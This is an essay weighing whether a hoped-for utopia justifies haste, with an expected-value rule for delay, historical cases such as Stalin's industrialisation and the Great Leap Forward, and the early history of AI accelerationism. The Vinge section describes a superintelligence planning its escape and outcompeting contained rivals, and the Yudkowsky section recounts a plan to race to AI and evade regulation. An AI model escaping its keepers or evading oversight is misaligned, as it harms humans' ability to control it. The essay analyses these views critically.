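# Does the prospect of a utopia justify rushing toward it?

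## The argument for rushing and what it needs to be true

Here, a utopia means a lasting condition of society far better than today's. People have often believed their own generation could reach one. Revolutionaries in France, Russia and China did, as did the first writers who expected a technological singularity, a point at which machines smarter than humans would make progress explosive. Today, most people who hope for utopia expect it to come from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Some of them conclude that humanity should get there as fast as it can. Others disagree because utopia may never arrive, and rushing may be what prevents it.

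Accelerationism is the view that people should develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (*Science*, 2025) describes a movement called "effective accelerationism" that has gained ground in Silicon Valley. Its members look to unrestricted progress in AI to solve humanity's problems, and they often argue that technological stagnation is more dangerous than uncontrolled progress.

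### The premises, stated and unstated

In its shortest form the argument runs:

1. An era is beginning that can lead to a lasting and very good condition of society.
2. Every year of delay loses some of that good.
3. Therefore people should hurry.

Economists would call the loss in the second step a cost of delay. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, gives it a concrete form: if AI can speed up medicine, then a ten-year delay means that nearly a billion people die of disease and old age whom faster progress might have saved. (That figure looks high. At the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom (2026) cites in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, ten years come to about 620 million deaths from all causes.)

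The problem is the word "can" in the first step. An enormous opportunity is a reason to care a great deal about what happens next, but that is compatible with going slowly. Karnofsky, who thinks this may well be the most important century in history, contrasts two reactions in *Call to Vigilance*. Someone who spots a possible billion-dollar company says "let's go for it", while someone who suspects that the whole future is at stake ought to say something closer to "I have to sit down and think about this one."

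To get from the first two steps to the third, the argument needs at least four more premises, which its defenders sometimes argue for and often leave out:

- The good outcome is likely enough to be worth the attempt.
- Speed does not lower its odds.
- Waiting would not secure it as well.
- The reckoning properly counts everyone who bears the risk.

How likely a good outcome must be to justify rushing depends partly on a person's tolerance for risk. Adam Kaufman, commenting on Katja Grace's 2025 post *Winning the power to lose*, observed that some people would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that serves human interests, while others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction even for a 90% chance of utopia. Such people could disagree about whether to rush even if they shared the same forecasts.

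The disagreement about how speed affects the odds of reaching a utopia is factual. Barnett holds that aircraft, elevators and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and that a pause would mostly interrupt this process. Grace raises a different worry in *The first future and the best future* (2024), on the blog of the research group AI Impacts. She argues that even with no risk of extinction, rushing means taking the first future people can reach, and that the systems they build first shape later ones. So the premise about speed has to cover the quality of the utopia as well as the chance of reaching one.

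The premise about waiting can be false even if the premise about speed is true. Hurrying might do no damage, and extra years might still bring better methods or a safer route to the same medicines. Extra years might also bring war or stagnation, so that waiting makes the odds worse. Effective accelerationists have this second possibility in mind.

A favourable average outcome does not settle who has the right to take the gamble. David Patterson illustrated this in a comment on Grace's post with the example of injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her natural lifespan to 200 years. The injection would greatly increase her life expectancy, but her mother would still be furious, and so would almost anyone.

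### Assured, probable, and dependent on speed

Enthusiasts for a coming utopia tend to conflate three claims: that the good outcome is assured, that it is probable, and that its probability doesn't depend on how fast people go. If the outcome is assured, the argument for hurrying is strong, since delay can only do harm. Very few people would defend that claim when pressed. They can defend some probability, but that alone doesn't show how fast to go, because the probability may depend on the speed.

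A doctor might give an untested drug and an operation the same 60% chance of success. Whether the drug works is a fact about chemistry, so testing it this year instead of next year doesn't change the odds. But the operation's success depends on how well the surgeon has prepared, so it would make sense to hurry with the drug and foolish to hurry with the operation.

The tool for comparing such cases is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A 30% chance of 100 good years and a 70% chance of none has an expected value of 30 good years.

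Suppose a utopia has only a 1% chance of coming about, haste doesn't change that chance, and a failed attempt does no harm. Arriving ten years sooner then adds a tenth of a good year in expectation, so hurrying is right despite the poor odds. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reasons similarly that even a 1% chance that people now alive will live to enjoy a civilisation spread across the stars could carry great weight, because they might gain billions of years of experience.

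Now suppose a utopia would last until a date 1,000 years from now, and that rushing would make it start now rather than in ten years but lower its chance of happening from 90% to 85%. The expected number of good years is 85% of 1,000, or 850, with rushing and 90% of 990, or 891, with waiting. Rushing is therefore a mistake here, even though the utopia is very likely.

### The break-even rule

Both examples follow from one inequality. Let p be the chance of the good outcome if people hurry, and let T be the number of years from now until the good condition would end. Waiting d years raises the chance by Δp but uses up d of the T years. Score each good year as 1, and score failure and the years of waiting as 0. Then hurrying is worth pT, waiting is worth (p + Δp)(T − d), and waiting is better when

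(p + Δp)(T − d) > pT.

Multiplying out and cancelling pT leaves ΔpT > (p + Δp)d. Dividing both sides by (p + Δp)T gives

**Δp / (p + Δp) > d / T.**

On the right is the fraction of the good period that the delay consumes. On the left is the fraction of the final chance of success that people owe to having waited. Solved for the gain itself, the rule reads Δp > pd / (T − d). For a ten-year delay it produces these thresholds:

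| Good period T | Gain needed if p = 1% | Gain needed if p = 30% | Gain needed if p = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 years | 0.11 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| 1,000 years | 0.01 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
| 1 million years | 1 in 10 million | 3 in a million | 9 in a million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 10 billion | 3 in a billion | 9 in a billion |

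The length of the good period largely determines how much waiting must improve the odds to be worthwhile. With a 30% chance of a utopia lasting a century, a ten-year wait must raise the chance by 3.3 percentage points, which is a substantial increase. If the utopia would last a billion years, a gain of about 3 in a billion is enough. The top right cell is odd but correct. Someone who already has a 90% chance of a century-long utopia should wait ten years only if waiting makes it certain, and above 90% no improvement could make up for the wait.

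The stakes are highest where failure would be permanent. An existential risk, such as that of an engineered pandemic killing everyone, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is the same arithmetic with T in the billions. Ord derives a similar rule in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where bringing progress forward is better than reducing risk roughly when the share of humanity's future that it gains exceeds the percentage increase in the chance of survival. Raising that chance from 80% to 81%, for example, is an increase of 1.25%. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, bringing progress forward by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival,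 and Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

This argument assumes that T ends at a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out. If the good condition would instead last equally long whenever it began, delay would not shorten it, and any gain in probability would justify waiting.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the T that someone's judgments imply. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. If the starting chance of a good outcome is 85%, a figure chosen for illustration, the first judgment implies a T of more than about 10 years and the second a T of less than about 860. That range is on the scale of human lives, perhaps much extended ones, and is far too short for a civilisation that might last a million years. This is consistent with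 Barnett's stated reason for speed, the benefit to people alive today. It also explains why he and a reader of *Astronomical Waste* can judge the same trade differently.

The rule does not tell us how large Δp is, and Δp also changes with d. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a long halt, concedes that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, traces the uncertainty to a single unknown, the productivity of safety research. In one of Gan's scenarios, development at full speed has a 75% probability of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. A plan that does safety research first and arrives at most a year late cuts this to 8%, provided the research is as productive as the plan requires. If avoiding catastrophe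 counts as the good outcome, p rises from 25% to 92%, enough to justify a year's wait for any good period longer than about a year and a half. If the research turns out to be useless, the same delay does not reduce the risk. Nobody has measured how productive the research would be, and the scenario rests on forecasters' judgments.

### What the rule leaves out

Scoring failure and waiting both at zero is harmless if a failed attempt leaves the world as it is today, because then only the improvement over today matters. It is a bad simplification if failure kills everyone, because rushing then risks the years of ordinary life that people would have had while waiting. If a year of ordinary life is worth a tenth of a year in utopia, the threshold for p = 30%, d = 10 and T = 100 falls from 3.3 to 2.2 percentage points. If it is worth three tenths, the threshold falls to zero, because a year of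 ordinary life is then worth exactly as much as a 30% chance of a year in utopia.

Some outcomes would be worse than extinction, such as a permanent tyranny in which most people suffer. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, and would last as long, then an attempt now with a 30% chance of success has a negative expected value, and delaying it is a gain even if the odds never improve. So an unlikely success is worth rushing toward only if little would be lost by failing, and effective accelerationists and cautious readers may have quite different failures in mind.

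Discounting, which means counting later benefits for less than earlier ones, greatly strengthens the case for rushing. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away has about a twentieth of the weight it would have today. A ten-year wait reduces the weight of everything after it by about a quarter. To make up for that, a 30% chance of reaching utopia must rise by some 10 percentage points, even if the utopia never ends. The earlier figure, without discounting, was three in a billion.

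People have long disputed whether that choice is defensible. Ord accepts discounting future money, since later recipients will probably be richer and benefit less from each dollar. He also accepts discounting for the chance that nobody will be around to benefit. But he rejects counting wellbeing for less merely because it comes later, and cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes a case for speed based on such impatience as getting to the good part sooner even if that means getting less of it. In Bostrom's 2026 model of people alive today, however, discounting often favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon.

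The rule also ignores deaths during the wait, and how much they matter depends on whose good counts. On the impersonal view, possible future people count as much as people alive now, so a painless extinction tomorrow would be an immense loss because of all the people who would never be born. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do count, so the same extinction is bad only for the lives it cuts short. Someone who dies during a ten-year wait gets nothing from the utopia that follows. If 1% of people die each year, nearly a tenth of those now living will miss it, and a 30% chance of utopia must rise by about 3.2 percentage points to compensate everyone now living as a group. The rule gives almost the same threshold for a utopia lasting a single century, but once deaths are counted this way, the threshold is that high even for a utopia lasting a billion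 years.

Several commenters on Grace's post estimated how much a year of delay would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. Logan Riggs, counting only living people, wanted a reduction of about one percentage point. Ryan Greenblatt, who also gives weight to the longer future, would accept 0.002 points if the deaths during that year were the only downside, and about 0.1 after allowing for the chance that a war or some other shock leaves the world worse placed to build AI later. The commenter habryka guessed that society at large would endorse a threshold near 0.01 points. Riggs's threshold is 500 times Greenblatt's lower one, mostly because they differ in how much they count people who do not yet exist.

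## From the French Revolution to the Great Leap Forward: haste toward an ideal society

In 1516 Thomas More placed the original Utopia on an island. By the late eighteenth century some writers were placing the ideal society in the future instead, and they believed history was already moving toward it. People could therefore reach it earlier or later. On 10 May 1793 Maximilien Robespierre told the National Convention, revolutionary France's governing assembly, that the progress of reason had prepared the revolution and that the deputies had a special duty to speed it up.

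### How a prediction became a reason for speed

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician who sat in the same assembly, backed the revolution of 1789 but opposed the constitution that Robespierre's allies put forward in 1793. They ordered his arrest, and he went into hiding, where he wrote the book now usually known as the *Sketch* (*Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* in the early English translation). In its last chapter, he asks why people who can predict natural events should not also sketch humanity's future from its past. He expected inequality between nations to disappear, inequality within them to shrink, and human beings to improve, with lives growing longer and no limit that anyone could name. In the closing pages, which a modern edition titles *Progress, Guaranteed*, he considers whether a growing population might outrun its food. He replies that the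 danger is remote, and that by then people will understand that they owe those not yet born happiness rather than existence. Condorcet died in a prison cell in March 1794, within days of his capture.

He was optimistic without calling for anyone's sacrifice. He expected schools, science and insurance funds to bring about much of the improvement, and a reader who shared his confidence could reasonably have waited for it to happen.

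In Karl Marx's theory of history, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarizes it, capitalism is the second-to-last stage. Its own flaws bring on a revolution, and a communist society of abundance, freedom and equality follows. Taken literally, the theory gives nobody a reason to act, since communism will come regardless. Marx's answer, in the preface to *Capital*, was that a society cannot skip stages of its development but can shorten and lessen the birth pangs. Politics could then change only how soon communism arrived and how much people suffered on the way. So belief in an assured outcome could make people hurry rather than wait. It also made the suffering easier to excuse, because some of it was coming anyway.

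By 1931 a Marxist party had ruled Russia for thirteen years. The plan for 1930 had called for industrial output to grow by 31 or 32%, but it grew by 25%. The plan for 1931 called for 45%. On 4 February 1931 Stalin (1931), in *The Tasks of Business Executives*, told a conference of factory managers that bad management and sabotage by engineers had caused the shortfall. He did not consider that the target might have been wrong. To people who asked whether the pace could slacken, he answered, "The tempo must not be reduced!" He said the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced nations and had to catch up in ten or go under. In June Stalin (1931), in *New Conditions*, conceded that while some branches of industry had grown by 40 to 50%, others had grown by no more than 20 to 30%.

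Most of the reasons he gave had little to do with paradise. Foreign powers had beaten a backward Russia many times, he said, and would do it again. He ranked a duty to workers abroad higher still, because he thought their liberation depended on Soviet success. Germany did invade ten years later, and his defenders have cited the speech as foresight ever since. That doesn't show that the whole programme was necessary. The economic historian Robert Allen, who simulated the Soviet economy in *Farm to Factory*, found that it could have industrialised nearly as fast without forcing peasants into collective farms. Forced collectivisation caused farm output to collapse and led, by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's count, to some 10 million deaths. (Many estimates for the famine of 1932 and 1933 alone fall between 5 and 8 million.)

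### The case against sacrificing the living

Alexander Herzen, a Russian socialist in exile, watched the revolution of 1848 fail in Paris and wrote *From the Other Shore* about it. A speaker in one of its dialogues asks whether people alive today must be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, supporting a floor for others to dance on some day. Maden (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous*, quotes this question and the speaker's view that an infinitely remote goal is a deception and that a real goal must be closer, such as the labourer's wage or pleasure in the work.

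The complaint is partly about unfairness, since the people holding up the floor never get to dance. The speaker also objects that a goal which keeps receding can justify any sacrifice without ever rewarding it. That objection doesn't apply to a goal with a date, such as a railway due to open in ten years, although some of its builders may die before the first train runs.

It is doubtful that Herzen held this view himself. *The Invisible Future* (2025), a blog essay, points out that the line belongs to an unnamed character, who also looks forward to a cataclysm in which the innocent and the guilty perish together. This character reasons that since each generation is an end in itself, nobody need weep when one is swept away. Herzen's book also contains the cry "long live chaos and destruction!" The argument about the caryatids is a good one, but Herzen cannot reliably be cited as a supporter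 of it. His reputation as an opponent of revolutionary sacrifice owes a lot to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who quoted him often.

Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher of science, rested his case on what planners can know. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, published in 1945, he contrasted utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society to a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, which changes one institution at a time and checks the result. His argument against utopian engineering goes roughly like this:

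1. Nobody can test the blueprint as a whole beforehand, because nobody has experience of a change that large.
2. Once the rebuilding starts, so many things change together that planners can't tell which of them caused a bad result.
3. The rebuilding brings years of hardship, so people complain. Planners expect complaints and learn to ignore or silence them, and they silence reasonable criticism along with the rest.
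4. Errors therefore come to light late, when they are already large, and the planners have to improvise.

Another difficulty, according to Alexander (2024) in *We can work it out*, is that rebuilding a society takes longer than one leader's life, and the next leader may not like the blueprint. Popper, in his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence*, expected planners to deal with this by force. He argued that science cannot settle which ideal is best, so people with rival ideals behave like rival churches, and a planner who needs everyone to keep to one aim for generations has to stamp out competing ideals.

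Popper concluded that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". He added that a principle of sacrificing the present to the future would also sacrifice each future period to the one after it. That is true only if no generation ever gets to stop and enjoy the result, and someone who expects a lasting utopia would say that one will. Popper's stronger argument is that one person's happiness does not make up for another's misery, but this is a moral premise, and people who add up expected value reject it.

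All of this is compatible with urgency. Popper wanted people to fight the most urgent evils, such as poverty and epidemics, directly. But speed matters to his argument because testing a reform takes time. A reform that spreads everywhere before the first results are in is untested, however modest the plan.

Popper's distinction is also hard to apply in advance. When he wrote *The Open Society*, he counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Alexander objects that some problems are so intertwined that solving them one at a time leaves a society at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a larger one would make them much better. The remedy would be to redesign a group of institutions together, which is still far short of rebuilding everything. But Alexander agrees with Popper that central planners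 lack the knowledge they need. He gives the example of Soviet planners who judged factories by how much raw material they used, so the factories made bigger sofas, and chandeliers so heavy that they could tear out their ceiling fixtures.

In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin (1988) argued mainly from uncertainty. The sacrifices are real, but the ideal for which people die remains unrealised. In the passages that Maden quotes, Berlin allows that sacrifice and even coercion may be justified for short-term goals if people's plight is desperate enough, but he rejects mass killing for distant goals.

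Uncertainty alone can't support that conclusion, since a large enough prize can justify great sacrifice in expected value even if the chance of success is small. To block the inference, Berlin needs either a limit on what anyone may do to other people, whatever the odds, or a reason to think the odds are close to zero. He has such a reason in the case of a perfect society, because people rightly value things they cannot all have in full. In a late address that The Great Ideas (2022) reprinted, his examples are that equality restrains the liberty of the gifted, justice conflicts with mercy, and spontaneity conflicts with planning. In an extract in an Open University course, he calls total human fulfilment "a metaphysical chimera". If he is right, no amount of sacrifice can achieve perfection. But a society could be far better than today's and still contain such conflicts. Against that more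 modest hope, Berlin has only the weaker observation that each generation's solutions create problems its parents did not foresee.

### The Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign, from 1958 to 1962, to industrialise China and bring it close to communism within years rather than generations. In November 1957 Mao announced that China would overtake Britain in steel within fifteen years, and by the following summer he was talking of two or three. China had made 5.35 million tonnes of steel in 1957. The leadership first set a target of 6.2 million for 1958, and had raised it to 10.7 million by August. To meet this target, officials sent tens of millions of people to dig ore and feed small furnaces, many of them at harvest time, and about 3 million tonnes of their output was unusable. In the same months the party merged almost the whole countryside into some 26,000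 people's communes, replaced family meals with communal kitchens, and told farmers to plough deeper and plant closer together.

Local officials competed to report record harvests. In September 1958 a county in Guangxi claimed 65 tonnes of rice from a single mu (a fifteenth of a hectare), or nearly 1,000 tonnes per hectare. Chinese rice fields then normally yielded less than 3 tonnes per hectare. The government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, almost double that of 1957, but later revised the figure to 200 million.

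The state took its share of the grain on the basis of such reports. China's statisticians published more realistic figures after Mao's death:

| Year | Grain harvest (million tonnes) | State procurement (million tonnes) | Share taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 195 | 48 | 25% |
| 1958 | 200 | 59 | 29% |
| 1959 | 170 | 67 | 40% |
| 1960 | 144 | 51 | 36% |
| 1961 | 148 | 40 | 27% |

The government announced a grain harvest of 270 million tonnes for 1959. It took 67 million tonnes that year, which was 25% of the announced harvest, the same share as in 1957, but 40% of the real harvest of 170 million tonnes. The state sold some of the grain back to the villages, yet the amount left per rural resident, including seed and fodder, fell from about 295 kilograms in 1957 to about 223 in 1959. China exported more than 4 million tonnes of grain that year.

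China's leaders knew fairly early that something was wrong. In the winter of 1958 and the spring of 1959, Mao criticised exaggerated reports and allowed some targets to be lowered. Then in July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote him a private letter about the losses. Mao circulated the letter, treated it as an attack, dismissed Peng, and started a campaign against "right opportunists" that punished more than 3 million people. Officials who had begun to admit shortfalls stopped. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province, party workers searched homes for grain they believed farmers were hiding, beat people who had none, stopped the starving from leaving, and intercepted letters asking for help. About a million of Xinyang's 8 million people died, according to the journalist Yang Jisheng in *Tombstone*.

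Estimates of the national death toll vary widely, mainly because deaths were poorly registered. The official death rate rose from 10.8 per thousand in 1957 to 12.0 in 1958, 14.6 in 1959 and 25.4 in 1960, then fell to 14.2 in 1961. The excess over the 1957 rate adds up to 23 per thousand, or roughly 15 million deaths in a population of about 660 million. Demographers who correct for unregistered deaths get higher totals. Peng Xizhe estimated 23 million, Ansley Coale 27 million, and Basil Ashton and colleagues 30 million. Yang's figure is 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter, who worked from party archives, estimates 45 million or more. The mathematician Sun Jingxian attributes most of the missing people to registration errors and argues for fewer than 4 million deaths, which few demographers accept.

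### Haste and coercion

The economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang estimated in 2005 that moving labour and other resources from farming to industry caused 33% of the collapse in grain output. They attributed another 28% to excessive procurement, which left farmers too hungry to work properly.

The diversion of labour and the untested spread of communes and new planting methods came about as close to pure haste as anything in the Great Leap Forward. It takes at least one harvest to find out whether a farming method works, but the communes covered the country before a full crop had grown under them. The plans for 1959 then relied on a 1958 harvest that nobody had measured properly.

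But a bad harvest need not kill tens of millions of people. In 2015 Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared showed that the countryside kept enough grain, on average, to avoid a severe famine if it had been spread evenly. They also found that death rates were higher where farmers grew more food per head, the opposite of what one would expect from crop failure. They traced this pattern to quotas that the state based on expected production and could not adjust once the harvest came in. Farmers were not free to refuse and keep the grain to eat, and because the state took a larger share from productive regions, overestimates hit those regions hardest.

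Dictatorship alone doesn't explain the famine, though. The same party had controlled the grain trade since 1953 without causing a famine on anything like this scale. When the leadership finally retreated in 1961, it imported grain, cut procurement, closed the communal kitchens and gave families back their private plots. The death rate returned to its earlier level within about a year, even though China was still a dictatorship. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that functioning democracies with a free press do not have major famines, because newspapers report hunger and governments fear elections. His argument would explain why nobody stopped the Leap in 1959, but not why it started to go wrong in 1958.

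Most likely, haste produced the large errors, and coercion prolonged them and turned them into mass death. The two causes can't be cleanly separated, because impossible targets gave officials a reason to lie about harvests and search kitchens for grain.

The same state later transformed the countryside again, with very different results. In 1978 some villages in Anhui province began to farm by household again, and local officials let them. Their harvests improved, other provinces followed, and by the end of 1983 almost every rural household had switched. Grain output rose from 305 million tonnes in 1978 to 407 million in 1984. The change was fast, undoing the communes in about five years, but it began with local trials and most farmers wanted it. *Popper's Return Engagement*, in The National Interest, recounts how three Chinese scholars declared at a 1987 conference in Wuhan that they had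 given up utopian engineering for the piecemeal kind.

### Distant ideals and justified urgency

The Polish philosopher Leszek Kolakowski defended utopian thinking in the 1950s, when he was still a Marxist. His essay "The Concept of the Left" argues that goals out of reach now will never be reached unless people state them while they still look impossible. He later became one of Marxism's harshest critics, and in "The Death of Utopia Reconsidered", a 1982 lecture, he warned that attempts to impose perfect brotherhood end in despotism. He still did not want utopians to disappear, because he thought a culture made up entirely of sceptics would stagnate.

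Others have defended utopia with fewer reservations. In *The Realness of Utopia*, Steinberg (2022), a historian of Russia, draws on the philosopher Ernst Bloch, for whom utopia disrupts the "merely factual". *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society* (Cornforth, 1968), a book-length reply to Popper, presents Marxism as a scientific way of working out and testing policies. Mao's party did little testing in 1958, so the Leap counts against Cornforth's account of Marxism in practice, if not in principle. But all of these writers defend having a distant ideal, which can give people a direction without setting how fast they should move.

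The history of abolition shows more directly that impatience can be right. In 1823 British campaigners founded a society for the "Mitigation and Gradual Abolition" of slavery. The next year Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker, responded with the pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833, but it required most of the roughly 800,000 people it freed to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for up to six years. Protests ended the arrangement in 1838. Popper and Berlin could both have agreed with Heyrick, because slavery was a concrete evil, ending it required no blueprint for a whole society, and delay harmed enslaved people who had not agreed to wait.

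Public health offers cases where urgency succeeded and where it failed. Smallpox was still killing about 2 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization set out to eradicate it within a decade. The last natural case occurred in October 1977. At the 1967 rate, a year's delay could have cost up to 2 million lives. The campaign moved fast and also changed its methods as it went. Its teams found that they could often stop the disease by tracing each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, instead of vaccinating everyone, and for this they needed prompt and honest reports of new cases. (They were not always gentle. In parts of South Asia some teams vaccinated people by force.)

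The World Health Organization's campaign against malaria, begun in 1955, was just as urgent but did not work. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, funds ran short, and in 1969 the organisation gave up on eradicating the disease worldwide in the near future. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, recorded only 17 cases in 1963 but had an epidemic of hundreds of thousands by the end of the decade. The failure was serious, but health workers could report it and governments could change course.

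The Great Leap Forward is poor evidence that haste in general ends in catastrophe, because critics of utopia picked it for how badly it ended, and because its speed came with terror and censorship. It is much better evidence about projects whose leaders act before they receive the reports that could correct their decisions, especially when the people who write the reports have reason to lie. A slow project can have the same fault, and slowing down helps only if someone uses the time to find out what is going wrong.

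Even after the Great Leap Forward, China could still change its policies in 1961, though far too late for those who had starved. Popper's trial and error and the record of successful reforms offer little reassurance about a failure that would leave nobody able to learn from it and try again.

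## 1993 to 2013: From "as fast as possible" to safety first

Robespierre, Stalin and Mao were hurrying toward societies that people would run and that later generations could in principle dismantle. The technologists who took up the hope of a utopia in the 1990s expected a change that might be irreversible. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would soon create minds greater than their own. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Those minds would design better ones in less time, and progress would accelerate out of control until the old ways of understanding the world no longer worked. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, called this event the Singularity.

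Vinge did not urge anyone to hurry towards the Singularity, which he thought nobody could prevent if it was possible at all. Automation brings such large economic and military advantages, he argued, that a country which bans it only lets someone else get there first. He also doubted that people could contain the result. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have a year to plan its escape for every half-minute of theirs. Rules strict enough to bind it would make it less capable than a rival without them, so competition would favour the rival. He considered human extinction possible and could imagine worse outcomes. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that the human era would end soon after people had the means to create superhuman intelligence, and asked whether they could guide events so as to survive.

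Vinge answered that people could still influence how the change began, much as a small push can decide how an avalanche starts. He had hoped that linking human brains with computers would be safer than building AI, but he ended up unsure, partly because enhanced individuals might become "a rather sinister elite". He admitted that he would rather watch the change from a thousand years away than from twenty. Like Marx, he expected history to reach a certain outcome whatever people did, but he thought they might still affect how good it was.

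### The case for any superintelligence, soon

Eliezer Yudkowsky came across Vinge's idea in a library copy of *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, written in 1998, he recalled agreeing at once and then thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he announced his web page "Staring into the Singularity" on a mailing list. The announcement included the page's "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky 1996, in *Sites*).

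His reasoning was odder than a hope for better medicine. In 2008 he wrote a series of blog posts about his early mistakes, and in one of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructed the argument he had held in 1997:

1. Perhaps life has no meaning and every outcome is equally good. In that case it makes no difference what anyone does, so the possibility drops out of any expected-value calculation.
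2. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is. They have failed to find out for thousands of years, so they need a smarter mind to do it.
3. If a superintelligence destroyed humanity, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be right. Nobody should object in the one case, and the other has already dropped out.

The first step is fine, because a possibility in which all actions are equally good can't favour any of them. The third step fails, because a machine might destroy humanity while pursuing a goal unrelated to what is right. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind able to work out the right thing would do it. If that were true, building the machine would guarantee a good outcome, and delay could only do harm.

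In a December 1996 reply on the list, Yudkowsky quoted a member called Twirlip, who couldn't see how Yudkowsky could be so sure and suggested that intelligence might level off instead of rising forever. In *Re*, another reply from the same exchange, Yudkowsky quoted a complaint that he was treating important open questions as closed.

### Racing nanotechnology

The first doubt arose over a different technology, molecular nanotechnology, which is the hypothetical engineering of machines that build things atom by atom. In 1997 or 1998, its enthusiasts were debating whether people could defend themselves against its use as a weapon. Some proposed impregnable walls of diamond-like material. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky recalls replying that diamond does not stop a nuclear bomb and that attack had been easier than defence since 1945. By the end of the debate, he had realised for the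 first time that humanity might not survive.

He still planned to build AI at full speed, but now he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that winning meant creating an AI, but that merely to avoid losing, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He wanted a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself. His deadline was 2010, though he preferred 2005. To meet it, he proposed open-source software and an industry growing as fast as the early web. He also wanted supporters to be ready to evade regulation, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

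An argument of this kind can be sound. Suppose that nanotechnological weapons would bring a 2% chance of extinction every year, and that superintelligence would remove the danger. Arriving ten years sooner then avoids a risk of about 18%. If a patient project would carry no danger of its own, hurrying is still worthwhile as long as the hurried project has less than an 18% chance of ending in catastrophe. Yudkowsky could ignore that second number because he took it to be zero. He thought a superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong. (The weapons did not arrive by 2010, and neither did the superintelligence.)

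In 2000 he began to study how to give an AI a morality, which he called Friendly AI, at first only as a contingency plan in case life turned out to have no meaning. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, having a fallback made it easier for him to doubt his earlier argument, but it also let him doubt it a little at a time. By 2001 he accepted that AI could be dangerous. He gave up the open-source project but changed little else in the plan. The institute he had helped to found would still start writing code as soon as it had the money.

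Yudkowsky dates his full reversal to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and saw what they would have done if they had worked. He gave his reasons in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted on 30 September 2008. He had made careful arguments for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake, but a good argument for taking a risk does not remove the danger. He had also been comparing his project with its rivals, when even the best project in the world could be far from good enough. And because he didn't know what made an AI safe, he couldn't estimate how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. He concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. He admits that this was hard to say in a field that respected people who were ready to write code.

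Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments. He expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than making one powerful, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race and have little effect on the future. Vladimir Nesov replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless the plan leads to a good outcome. This is too strong, because being first does help if a rival's AI would end in disaster nine times out of ten and one's own six times out of ten. Carl Shulman roughly conceded this, saying that the argument for cutting precautions to beat someone more reckless is not wrong in itself, but that people misapply it through bias.

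Another commenter asked whether such caution would have justified delaying the water wheel, since nobody could have proved that it wouldn't lead to humanity's downfall. This is a good objection to demanding certainty, which no invention could provide, but it has less force against someone who compares the size of a risk with what would be lost by waiting.

Yudkowsky has argued for caution since then, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares were still answering people who would rather gamble on superintelligence now. His change of mind is weak evidence about AI, though. He had been confident and wrong before, the machines he feared did not exist in 2002, and one case doesn't show how many people moved in the opposite direction. He also wrote the posts to illustrate how irrational belief works, as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* explains, and he warns that he doesn't fully trust his memory of the 1997 argument.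 The 1999 plan is a better source on what he believed, and it confirms the race against nanotechnology.

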